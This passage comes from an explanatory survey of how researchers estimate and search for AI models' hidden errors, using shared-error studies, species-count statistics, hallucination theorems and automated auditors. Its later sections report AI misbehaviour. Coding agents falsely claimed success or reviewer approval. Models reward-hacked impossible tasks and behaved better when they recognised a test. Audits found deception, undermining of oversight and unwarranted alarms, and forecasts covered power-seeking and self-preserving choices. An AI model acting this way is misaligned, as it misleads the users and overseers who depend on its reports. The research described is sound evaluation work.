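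Of the 172 shared errors, 75 concerned a single question, whether a script is "used for religion". In every case the models answered yes and the database recorded no. Historians could reasonably disagree about many of these, since the answer depends on how much religious use is enough to count. Fukui acknowledges the problem and shows that the models' errors still follow similar patterns when this question is excluded. The remaining 97 are far more than chance would predict, though some of them may also rest on debatable classifications.

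Flawed questions can also partly explain why better models agree on more errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models both give the truly correct answer to all 50. On the other 950, they err independently and choose wrong options at random. If each is wrong on 30% of the 950, they will match on 58% of the questions that the key marks wrong for both. If each is wrong on only 10%, they will match on 89%. The more accurate models appear to share more errors because most of their matching answers are correct ones that the key marks as wrong.

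Some apparent shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. In Ding's study, all the models disagreed with the key on at least one item where the key may have been wrong. But such mistakes can't explain every shared error. Gorbett and colleagues also found correlated errors on simple statements about cities, numbers and translations, where hardly anyone would dispute the ground truth. The correlation was 0.28 for written answers and 0.36 for probes.

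Models can also miss the same questions because they share a preference for certain answer letters. Two models that both avoid option D will tend to miss questions whose answer is D, whatever they know. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 exam questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general ability, the strongest pattern came from letter preferences. One small model answered "A" to 81% of the questions. When Ali reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders, the remaining pattern was barely significant and depended mainly on that small model and two pairs of nearly identical releases.

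The test doesn't rule out shared gaps, because it could easily have missed a small group of questions that depend on the same missing fact. But it shows that researchers can't infer shared gaps from multiple-choice errors alone. Letter preferences can't explain the errors on the mathematics problems or the facts from Arabic Wikipedia, because those had no lettered options. For obscure facts, a lack of training text is the most plausible explanation, though Aijaz and colleagues didn't examine the training text.

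The cause of a shared error affects what a user can do about it. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question can expose a preference for certain letters, and an expert can correct a flawed answer key. The user needs an independent source to detect a falsehood that several models learned from the same books.

### When another model helps

A second model can still be useful. Chen found that when models were about equally accurate, a varied group did better than a group with highly correlated errors. The gains came from using models that failed on different questions, not from adding more models. In Ali's experiments, agreement with two larger models was a better guide to whether an answer from Qwen2.5 7B was right than 100 repeated answers from Qwen2.5 7B itself. A second model can supply a fact that the first one lacks, while asking the first model again cannot.

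Comparing models' answers may be more useful for deciding which answers to check than for choosing one by majority vote. On the Colombian questions, all 15 models were right on 95, all were wrong on 5, and they were divided on the other 205. Someone who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed would have missed at most 5 errors, but would have had to check at least 205 of the 305 answers, with a reliable source for each. Not all 5 of the shared errors came from a lack of knowledge, since one question was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed legal doctrine, and one referred to a document that the researchers hadn't given to the models.

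## Estimating how much remains unseen

In the test on Colombian law, an answer key revealed the errors that all 15 models shared. Without a key, nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed, but statistical methods can sometimes estimate how many there are. Statisticians developed these methods for problems such as estimating how many species a naturalist has yet to catch. The methods use either the number of items that appear only once in a sample or the overlap between two separate searches, and they work without knowing what the unseen items are.

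### Items seen only once

Suppose a company draws 1,000 user questions at random, sorts them by topic and finds 50 topics that occur exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of all the topics that the sample hasn't shown, which is also the chance that the next question will be on a new topic. Alan Turing devised an estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of items seen once, $f_1$, by the sample size $n$:

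$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{50}{1000} = 5\%$$

This works because each question in the sample can be treated as if it were the next one drawn. Its topic is missing from the other 999 questions only if that topic occurred once. This was true of 50 of the 1,000 questions, so a further question should have a new topic about 5% of the time. More exactly, an item with probability $p$ turns up exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ leaves $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is the item's probability multiplied by the chance that $n-1$ draws all miss it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for any distribution.

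The 5% could consist of 100 topics with a probability of 0.05% each or a million topics that are far rarer, so it doesn't give the number of unseen topics. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain that methods for estimating the total have to assume a minimum probability for each item. It is easier to estimate how many new items a second sample would reveal. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya with 118 species he had caught once, 74 he had caught twice, 44 he had caught three times, and so on up to 15. A formula by Good and George Toulmin alternately adds and subtracts these counts:

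$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75$$

Another two years of trapping should therefore yield about 75 new species. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that when the second sample is no larger than the first, the formula's worst-case error is at most twice the lowest possible.

For a second sample $t$ times as large as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species caught $s$ times by $t^s$. If Corbet had planned four more years, $t$ would be 2, and the six species he had caught 15 times would alone add $2^{15} \times 6$, or 196,608, to the estimate. Later versions of the formula shrink the weights for species caught many times. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that these versions can extrapolate reliably for $t$ up to a constant multiple of $\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the first sample, and that no method can do substantially better for every distribution.

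### Two reviewers

The second approach, capture-recapture, gets its name from ecologists who mark the animals they catch and see how many of a later catch have marks. Suppose two people separately review a long report that a language model wrote. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's errors. If this reviewer finds half of all errors, then 15 is half of the total:

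$$\hat{N} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together they have found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. A correction for small counts changes the estimated total from about 30 to 29.5. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection by applying it to 13 reviews of planned features. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they couldn't check their estimates at the time.

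The calculation assumes that the reviewers find errors independently. Suppose the report contains 60 errors. Independent reviewers who found 20 and 15 of them would have about $60 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = 5$ in common, and the estimate would be correct at $20 \times 15 / 5 = 60$. But if some errors are easier than others for both reviewers to find, they might have 10 in common. The estimate would then be 30, and the reviewers would believe that 5 errors remained when there were 35. An overlap of 10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between what the two reviewers find, close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured between the errors of nine models.

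The three counts are identical in both cases, so they can't reveal the mistake. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on three incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, with a separate ledger giving the true number. When the simulated losses were random, the method's 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro raised the losses by a fifth for the actions that one of the logs couldn't show, the intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time but were barely wider. The method can work when its conditions hold. In a live test with real failures of the logging software, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that passed integrity checks. Another 23 runs failed those checks.

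Mistakes in matching the reviewers' findings can also distort the estimate. If the reviewers describe 5 of their 10 shared errors so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimate doubles to 60. Ecologists have the same problem when a mistake in a genetic test makes one animal look like two, and they call the extra animals ghosts. Failed matches make the estimate too high, whereas shared blind spots make it too low, but there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

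Language models could act as the reviewers, but they often share errors. Theodoro also cites an attempt to estimate the number of mistakes in a dataset's labels from the overlap between the mistakes that different language models found. The estimate's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the mistakes found.

### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, treated a language model's answers as catches of butterflies. They asked a model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, and used Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites to remove invalid answers. Two names that led to the same web page counted as one theorem. The researchers then counted how many theorems had appeared once, twice and so on, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many queries. If $n_s$ is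 the number of theorems seen $s$ times, the estimate is

$$\hat{N}_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s \, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right)$$

Here $t$ is 100 and $k$ is a cut-off of 6, 8 or 10. The last factor is the chance of at least $s$ successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$, and it keeps the weights from growing too large. The seen knowledge ratio is the number of theorems seen divided by the estimated total.

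| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Seen knowledge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5, but its estimated total was higher because of how its rare answers were distributed. Li and colleagues conclude that rankings based only on the knowledge models have shown can be misleading. They say that models typically express 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but seven of the nine models they tested on theorems expressed more than half of their estimated total. For human diseases, the share ranged from 23% to 100%.

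Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many theorems would appear only there, and their predictions came close to the true number. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest, while the published totals rely on extrapolating by a factor of 100. Theory offers a useful guarantee only for factors on the order of the natural logarithm of the sample size. For the 600,000 theorems requested, that logarithm is about 13, so a factor of 100 is well beyond the guaranteed range.

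Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates levelled off at around 80. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula forces them to level off. When $k$ is 8, the weights approach 8, −28, 56 and so on as $t$ grows, so the estimate stops rising however many theorems remain unseen. The large weights also make the estimate sensitive to matching errors. At a factor of 100, each theorem seen once adds about 7.7 unseen theorems and each one seen twice subtracts about 26. If one theorem appears once under each of two names and is counted as two, the estimated total rises by about 43.

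The totals also probably don't measure knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet surely knew more than 201 theorems, and more than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Some models repeat the same famous examples, so a fixed request for 20 theorems rarely produces others. Clearer instructions and more random sampling raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. The estimate therefore describes how many theorems a model would eventually name in reply to a particular prompt. A question about an obscure theorem might reveal knowledge that the prompt never would.

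Because the procedure discards invalid answers, it estimates how many valid answers a model could give but hasn't yet given, not how many errors remain unseen. Researchers could instead keep the false answers and estimate how many different ones have yet to appear. They would need a reliable way to identify false answers, and they would count any falsehood repeated on their reference sites as correct.

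### Missing facts and hallucination

Kalai and Vempala used the same statistics to predict a minimum rate of hallucination. They considered arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch on Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Let $\widehat{MF}$ be the number of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of appearances. Apart from terms that are usually small, they proved that

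$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration}$$

The argument has four steps.

1. By Turing's estimate, $\widehat{MF}$ is close to the missing mass, so it approximates how often new text will state a fact that the training text lacks.
2. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. (Calibration here concerns how often the model generates statements, not how confident it is in answers.)
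3. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones.
4. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training can reduce the rate but makes the model less well calibrated. The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, they note, because a program could avoid it by answering from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know".

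In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction on simple models trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration rose too. In further experiments, which included larger language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models overconfident about them reduced hallucination by up to 40%.

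Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. Suppose at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, and nothing in the training text makes any unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Each then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. If a model gives even one of them a nonzero probability, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it will sometimes hallucinate. More training text doesn't solve the problem as long as the model still produces unseen statements, though feedback about which statements are true might. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen.

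These theorems are especially relevant to unknown unknowns because they estimate how often a model will be wrong without identifying a single error. But many of the errors they predict should be fairly easy to notice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, so anyone who repeated the question would have had a warning. The theorems also assume that the training text contains no errors, so the minimum error rate they give doesn't include falsehoods learned from that text, such as the wrong date for the Treaty of Nanking. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in the training text. Most publications are mentioned more than once, so invented citations probably have another cause.

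### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may want to know how often a model will do something that it never did in testing. If none of 900 test queries produces the behaviour, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is about one in 300. At that rate, 90,000 queries would still produce about 300 cases. Turing's estimate doesn't help here, because the test produced no cases to count.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each query by measuring the probability $p$ that the model's response would show the behaviour, which can be well above zero even if the behaviour doesn't occur. They converted each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and used the ten highest scores in the test. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score follows a nearly straight line at the high end. Extending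 that line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

In tests of misuse, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The team also tested whether any of thousands of different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability under any instruction were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had made the model favour the bad option, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

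A developer could use the same method to forecast a particular false answer, but only after deciding which answer to look for and how to recognise it. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. People who use a model for a new purpose could easily provoke errors that the forecast doesn't cover.

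### Can an AI system find what nobody knows?

Some AI systems search for new knowledge in rounds. They generate candidates, such as proofs or molecules, keep those that pass a check, and train on them before the next round. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses the limits of this process mathematically and shows that Turing's estimate can't measure how much such a system has left to discover. If 50 of 1,000 candidates appear once, the estimate is that about 5% of further candidates will differ from those in the batch. But all of these could be invalid or already found in earlier rounds, so the chance of a discovery might be zero.

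If retraining never makes an impossible candidate possible, the system can only find items it had some chance of generating at the start. Language models usually give at least a tiny probability to any text, so in practice the limit depends on what the system can generate with the available computing power. Retraining can also narrow this range. If the system keeps rewarding its early successes, the probability of an undiscovered item can shrink exponentially relative to theirs, and the system may never find it. Tying each new version of the model to a fixed original prevents this, but doesn't add anything the original couldn't produce.

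As discoveries become rarer, a larger share of the new items that pass a check are wrong. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the check passes 1% of these and every valid one. When 10% of candidates are new and valid, about one in 21 of the new items it accepts is wrong. When that share falls to 0.1%, five in six are wrong. Each new discovery also takes more candidates to find. If the probability of the $j$th most likely item is proportional to $1/j^2$, finding twice as many items takes about four times as many candidates.

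Avestimehr and colleagues suggest that human experts can help by proposing candidates the system wouldn't generate or by directing it to new areas. They acknowledge that their model treats discoveries as separate items and so doesn't cover changes in the concepts people use.

### Items that the sample can't contain

All these estimates depend on how people define an item. If the company in the first example treats every exact wording as a separate topic, nearly all of its 1,000 questions will occur once and the missing mass will be close to 100%. If it uses only "medicine", "history" and "other", the missing mass will be zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied Turing's approach to data from wearable sensors to estimate how often a system would encounter conditions that its data barely covered. The estimate grew sharply as the definitions of the conditions became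 finer. The right definition depends on which differences matter, and people can't include a difference they have never noticed.

An estimated missing mass of zero means only that the same kind of sampling is unlikely to produce anything new. Suppose somebody had collected every question that doctors asked about infected wounds in 1850 and found that none occurred only once. The estimate would correctly predict that the next doctor's question would be a familiar one. But no doctor would have asked which antibiotic to use, so that question could not have affected the estimate.

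Some questions can't appear in one sample but would appear in another. Patients who don't know that two medicines can interact won't ask a chatbot about it, so a sample of patients' questions can't show how often they overlook an interaction. Pharmacists do ask about interactions, and adding their questions would reveal the gap. But someone would first have to suspect that the patients' questions were incomplete and know to consult pharmacists.

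## Searching for confident errors

An estimate of how many errors remain doesn't show where they are. Researchers have been developing ways to find them since at least 2011, first for classifiers and more recently for language models.

### Classifiers that are confidently wrong

In this research, an unknown unknown is usually a case that a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. If the confidence is low, the error is a known unknown. The definition doesn't depend on whether users can detect the error, so one that is obvious to them still counts.

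*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that predicts which university students will fail a maths course. Most students in its training data already knew a lot of maths, and those who spent little time on the course videos usually passed. A struggling student also spends little time on the videos, so the program confidently predicts a pass, the teachers don't step in, and the student fails.

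The exam reveals that error, but many others are never discovered. A company that keeps advertisements away from hate speech may never learn that its classifier has missed a page. Random checks are a slow way to find out. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier is right about 95% of pages of either kind. In a sample of 20,000 pages, about 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them. Reviewers would have to read the whole sample to find it, and would also see about 1,000 harmless pages that were wrongly flagged. They could find errors faster by checking the pages where the classifier's confidence is lowest, but those errors are known unknowns.

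### Paying people to beat the machine

That example comes from *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), which turned the search into a game. Players recruited online earned a cent for every five web addresses they submitted, and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted human judges decided which pages it had misclassified.

The first version didn't work well because players waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. When the researchers instead showed them the classifier's label immediately, players submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the label was wrong. The researchers therefore split the game into two tasks, one for each kind of error,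 and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong label.

For comparison, students checked pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages checked for hate speech and 16% of those checked for adult content, compared with 27% and 25% of the pages that players submitted. This comparison probably overstates the game's advantage, because players saw the classifier's label before submitting a page, and the figures exclude any pages they tried but didn't submit. Better evidence for the game is that the classifier had been 100% confident about a quarter of the errors players found, whereas most of the errors students found were near its decision threshold.

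A new classifier trained on some of the players' finds could label the others fairly well, but it did poorly on the errors the students had found. The players had evidently discovered whole types of page that the original classifier handled badly. Hatred of dwarves, which Attenberg and colleagues mention as a real but rare form of hate speech, is the kind of thing a developer could easily overlook and a random sample would hardly ever contain.

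### Choosing where to buy labels

The game relied on players to think of places to look. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gave that job to an algorithm, so people only had to label the cases it selected. The paper's example is a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly in these photos, so the classifier may rely on it and confidently label a white dog as a cat. If one white dog gets the wrong label, others probably will too, and the algorithm uses this pattern to select cases.

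1. Choose a label for which mistakes are costly, such as "cat", and collect every case that the classifier gives that label with confidence above a threshold.
2. Divide these cases into groups with short descriptions, each a list of conditions on the recorded features. A program repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining cases relative to a penalty. The penalty is higher for long descriptions, for groups whose members differ in their features or confidence, and for groups that resemble other groups.
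3. Buy the true label of one random case from each group.
4. Give every group a score, buy another label from the group with the highest score, and repeat until the money runs out.

Step 4 is a bandit method, named after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. A gambler with several slot machines has to choose between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. If $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from group $i$, $n_i$ is the number of labels bought from it and $n$ is the number bought altogether, the score is

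$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Finding an error earns a reward of 1, minus the cost of the label. Each group's score is its average reward so far plus a second term, which is large for groups with few labels. Suppose labels cost nothing, 20 labels from group A have revealed six errors, and two labels from group B have revealed none. A scores 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 and B scores 0 + 1.76 = 1.76, so the next label comes from B. If seven more labels from B reveal no errors, B's score falls below A's and the search returns to A.

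Ordinary bandit methods assume that drawing from a group doesn't deplete it, but each label uses up a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore gave less weight to old results from a group as its cases ran out. If a group had 100 cases left after one result and has 80 left now, that result has a weight of 0.8.

They tested the algorithm on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photos of cats and dogs, and let it request labels for up to 20% of the confident cases. On the photos, it requested many labels from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the training data lacked, and fewer from a group of white cats. On all four datasets, its choices were closer to an ideal series of choices than those made by random selection or by methods that picked the least certain cases or the cases least like the training data.

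In three of the tests, the researchers had created the errors by removing groups of examples from the training data, so there were clusters to find. They also set the confidence threshold at only 0.65. A calibrated classifier would be wrong about 35% of the time at that level, so anyone who read the score would have reason to expect errors.

The method also depends on which features are recorded. In the maths course, the program has no data on what students knew beforehand. If struggling students and well-prepared ones behave alike online, every group will contain both, and the search will do no better than random checks.

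### Many errors of the same kind

In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) objected to scoring a search by the number of errors it finds. A near copy of a known error counts as much as the first sign of a new weakness. The count also doesn't reflect how much of a weakness the examples reveal, or whether similar cases are common or rare. A bandit method makes the first problem worse because it keeps returning to the group where it has already found errors.

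They proposed a measure of how well the errors found so far represent the cases that people are likely to submit:

$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x, q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of errors found, $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence about test case $x$, and $\text{sim}(x,q)$ is the similarity of $x$ to error $q$, from 0 to 1. For each test case, only the most similar error counts.

Suppose a classifier labels 60 photos of tabby cats and 40 of black cats as dogs, all with confidence 0.9. Each photo has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to others of the same kind and 0 to photos of the other kind. Finding the first tabby adds 43.4 to the total. A second tabby adds only 0.2, while the first black cat adds 29.0. A simple count of errors would rise by 1 with each find.

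In one experiment, Bansal and Weld trained a classifier without any photos of black cats. The first five errors found by an ideal bandit policy were mostly tabbies near what looked like a cage. The policy had found a weakness the researchers hadn't planted, but it then kept finding similar errors. Their own method, which chooses the case with the highest expected gain in coverage, found a more varied set.

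Across four datasets, their method scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on the coverage measure, partly because the bandit's designers had a different goal. The measure also counts similar cases that the classifier labels correctly, so a single error surrounded by correct labels can produce a high score.

People and algorithms can also work together to find these errors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes summarising a classifier's confident decisions as simple rules, then challenging paid workers to come up with examples that contradict them.

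### Searching for a language model's errors

Researchers looking for a classifier's errors can start from existing cases, but those looking for a language model's errors usually have to write the questions too. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, generated questions from the 28.8 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. The search starts with 40 random paragraphs, and GPT-4o turns each into 25 multiple-choice questions, including rewordings. If the model under test gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the search looks for similar paragraphs in the next round.

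After the same number of questions, error rates averaged 38% across eight models with this search, compared with 30% with an earlier method. When the researchers chose paragraphs at random instead, the error rate barely rose from round to round. They didn't measure the models' confidence, so low confidence might have flagged some of the errors.

In *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the questions and uses web searches or short programs to establish the answers. The search uses almost the same bandit formula to choose which earlier question to build on. The language model can then write a question on a new topic or vary one that the tested model got wrong. A program then groups the failures by topic and type of mistake. It also compares failures at the edge of each group with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, to see where the weakness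 ends.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the failures found by the search formed ten groups, while a similar number of failures from existing benchmarks formed only four. Few groups contained failures from both sources. One of the isolated weaknesses in newer models concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of atomic spectra that few people would think to test in a general chatbot. Depending on the model, 32% to 51% of the failures didn't fit into any group.

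*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. One language model chooses what kind of reasoning to test, another writes a question that a participant might naturally ask, and a third scores the assistant's answer against the transcript. The scorer is not given the target of the search. On five transcripts, 7.1% of the questions exposed a failure, compared with 2.9% when the kind of reasoning was chosen at random.

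The researchers didn't specify the types of failure in advance. The most common were paraphrases that overstated what people had said, followed by unjustified quantities and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. The strongest assistant tended to list tasks that no one in the meeting had assigned.

The results depended heavily on the scorer. When it scored only the answers' faithfulness to the transcript, not their completeness, the share of failures fell from 7.1% to 5.2%. The assistants were still leaving out important information, but the search no longer counted those omissions as failures. In a separate test, the full scorer caught 81% of bad answers, as judged mainly by another company's model.

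Five models all failed 124 of the 1,047 questions that exposed a failure, and Khairy and colleagues recommend these 124 as an especially hard test. But the scorer may have marked some correct answers wrong, and keeping only the failed questions also keeps those mistakes, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

### Automated auditors

Some searches look for bad behaviour instead of wrong facts. The AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool for such searches, in October 2025. A language model called the auditor receives a short instruction, invents a scenario and simulates the user and any software involved. The model under test responds, and a third model scores the conversation. Anthropic built such auditors because its researchers couldn't test the growing range of possible behaviours by hand.

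Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse, all dangers that researchers already had in mind. *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reports a less expected result, which was that some models raised the alarm about harmless actions because of cues in the story. Someone testing whether models report wrongdoing might never have tried a scenario with no wrongdoing in it.

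How much an auditor finds depends on the information people give it. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, in which a model given an impossible coding task uses an unintended workaround. The study tried four pairings of auditor and target, with about 20 audits per condition. Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average score in one pairing from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of this effect remained when the auditor received only the summary from the benchmark's paper, which described the behaviour and how to test for it. Giving the auditor an unrelated codebase for inspiration lowered the average score in another pairing from 4.8 to 1.3.

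Because the models under test were the same throughout, a low score can mean either that a behaviour is rare or that the auditor didn't think of the right scenario. People also can't write a helpful summary of a behaviour they haven't imagined. A model may behave better if it recognises a test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

Tests of auditors don't establish how well they find problems that nobody expected. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask an auditor to identify it. One set of instructions tells the auditor that there is definitely something to find, and the model that marks its answer receives a description of the planted behaviour. When an auditor searches for real unknown unknowns, it doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and nobody has a description to check its answer against.

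### Looking through transcripts

Another approach is to search records of what AI agents have done. A single record can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, too much for people to read routinely. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to name the main failures in each record. It then sorts the failures into groups and subgroups until, according to the tool's instructions, a developer could take a clear next step.

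Docent showed that some failures on InterCode, a test of hacking skills, occurred because the agent tried to use software packages that were missing from the test environment. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so anyone using the original score to judge the danger would have underestimated the model. Transluce also found that GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly at one task, began producing nonsense about "chestnut facts", a behavior that no benchmark has a category for.

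Records of real use can reveal errors passed off as success. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentations of success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A user who believed such a claim would have been confidently wrong about whether the job was done.

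Outside evaluators also study these records. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses them alongside test scores to catch problems that would undermine its conclusions about what models can do. People can also explore agents directly. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents that had email accounts and control of a computer. Some made ordinary requests and others looked for weaknesses. Together they found ten vulnerabilities.

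Sorting the failures still takes some human judgment. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduced this work by asking people about only the most uncertain cases. The method got competitive results on several groups of errors in toxic comment detection with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had already defined those groups, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find one that nobody had described.

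### Who decides that an answer is wrong

All these searches need someone or something to recognise an error once they reach it.

| Search | What decides that a case is an error |
|---|---|
| Attenberg and colleagues | Trusted human judges |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | The labels in the datasets |
| Song and colleagues | An answer that GPT-4o takes from a Wikipedia paragraph |
| Huang and colleagues | An answer established by web search or calculation |
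| Khairy and colleagues | A language model with the meeting transcript |
| Slater and colleagues | A panel of three language models, which agreed only moderately |

The search by Song and colleagues could find a model's error in dating the Treaty of Nanking to 1843, even if no user had questioned it, because Wikipedia gives 1842. It would miss the error if Wikipedia also said 1843. Five students checked 1,000 of the generated questions and approved them all, but they compared the answers only with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

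A guided search can lead people away from errors that the labeller shares. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of the cases in group A, 10% in group B and none in group C. The labeller makes the same mistakes as the model in A, labels everything correctly in B, and wrongly rejects 20% of the model's answers in C. The search will record error rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. It will then sample most from C, where the model makes no errors, and least from A, where it makes the most. Collecting more labels won't correct this, because it only makes the wrong estimates more precise.

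Specialists make better labellers because they can recognise errors that ordinary users miss. This ability also makes sandwiching possible. Later events sometimes reveal the correct label too. Exam results show which students fail a maths course, and a customer who finds a strange payment on a bill reports fraud that the bank's classifier missed.

People can also notice that something is odd without knowing the right answer, as with the chestnut facts. This helps them catch strange behaviour and contradictions, but not a falsehood that everyone believes, because it doesn't look odd.

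## Detecting missing questions and missing concepts

The patient who asks only about the dose of a new medicine gets a correct answer, so a search for wrong answers will miss the conversation. Someone can detect the missing question about the other medicine only by knowing more than the patient and the chatbot do, or by noticing a sign that the two have overlooked something. Researchers have tried both approaches.

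### Structured Ignorance Certificates

*Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, trains a language model to describe a gap in its knowledge instead of guessing. The certificate is a form with four fields:

- the combination of subjects that the model lacks
- the concepts needed to answer the question
- a search query that might find the answer
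- the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it is ignorant

For a question about how patent law affects the spread of resistant bacteria, a certificate might list "patent term" and "selection pressure", along with a suggested search that combines them.

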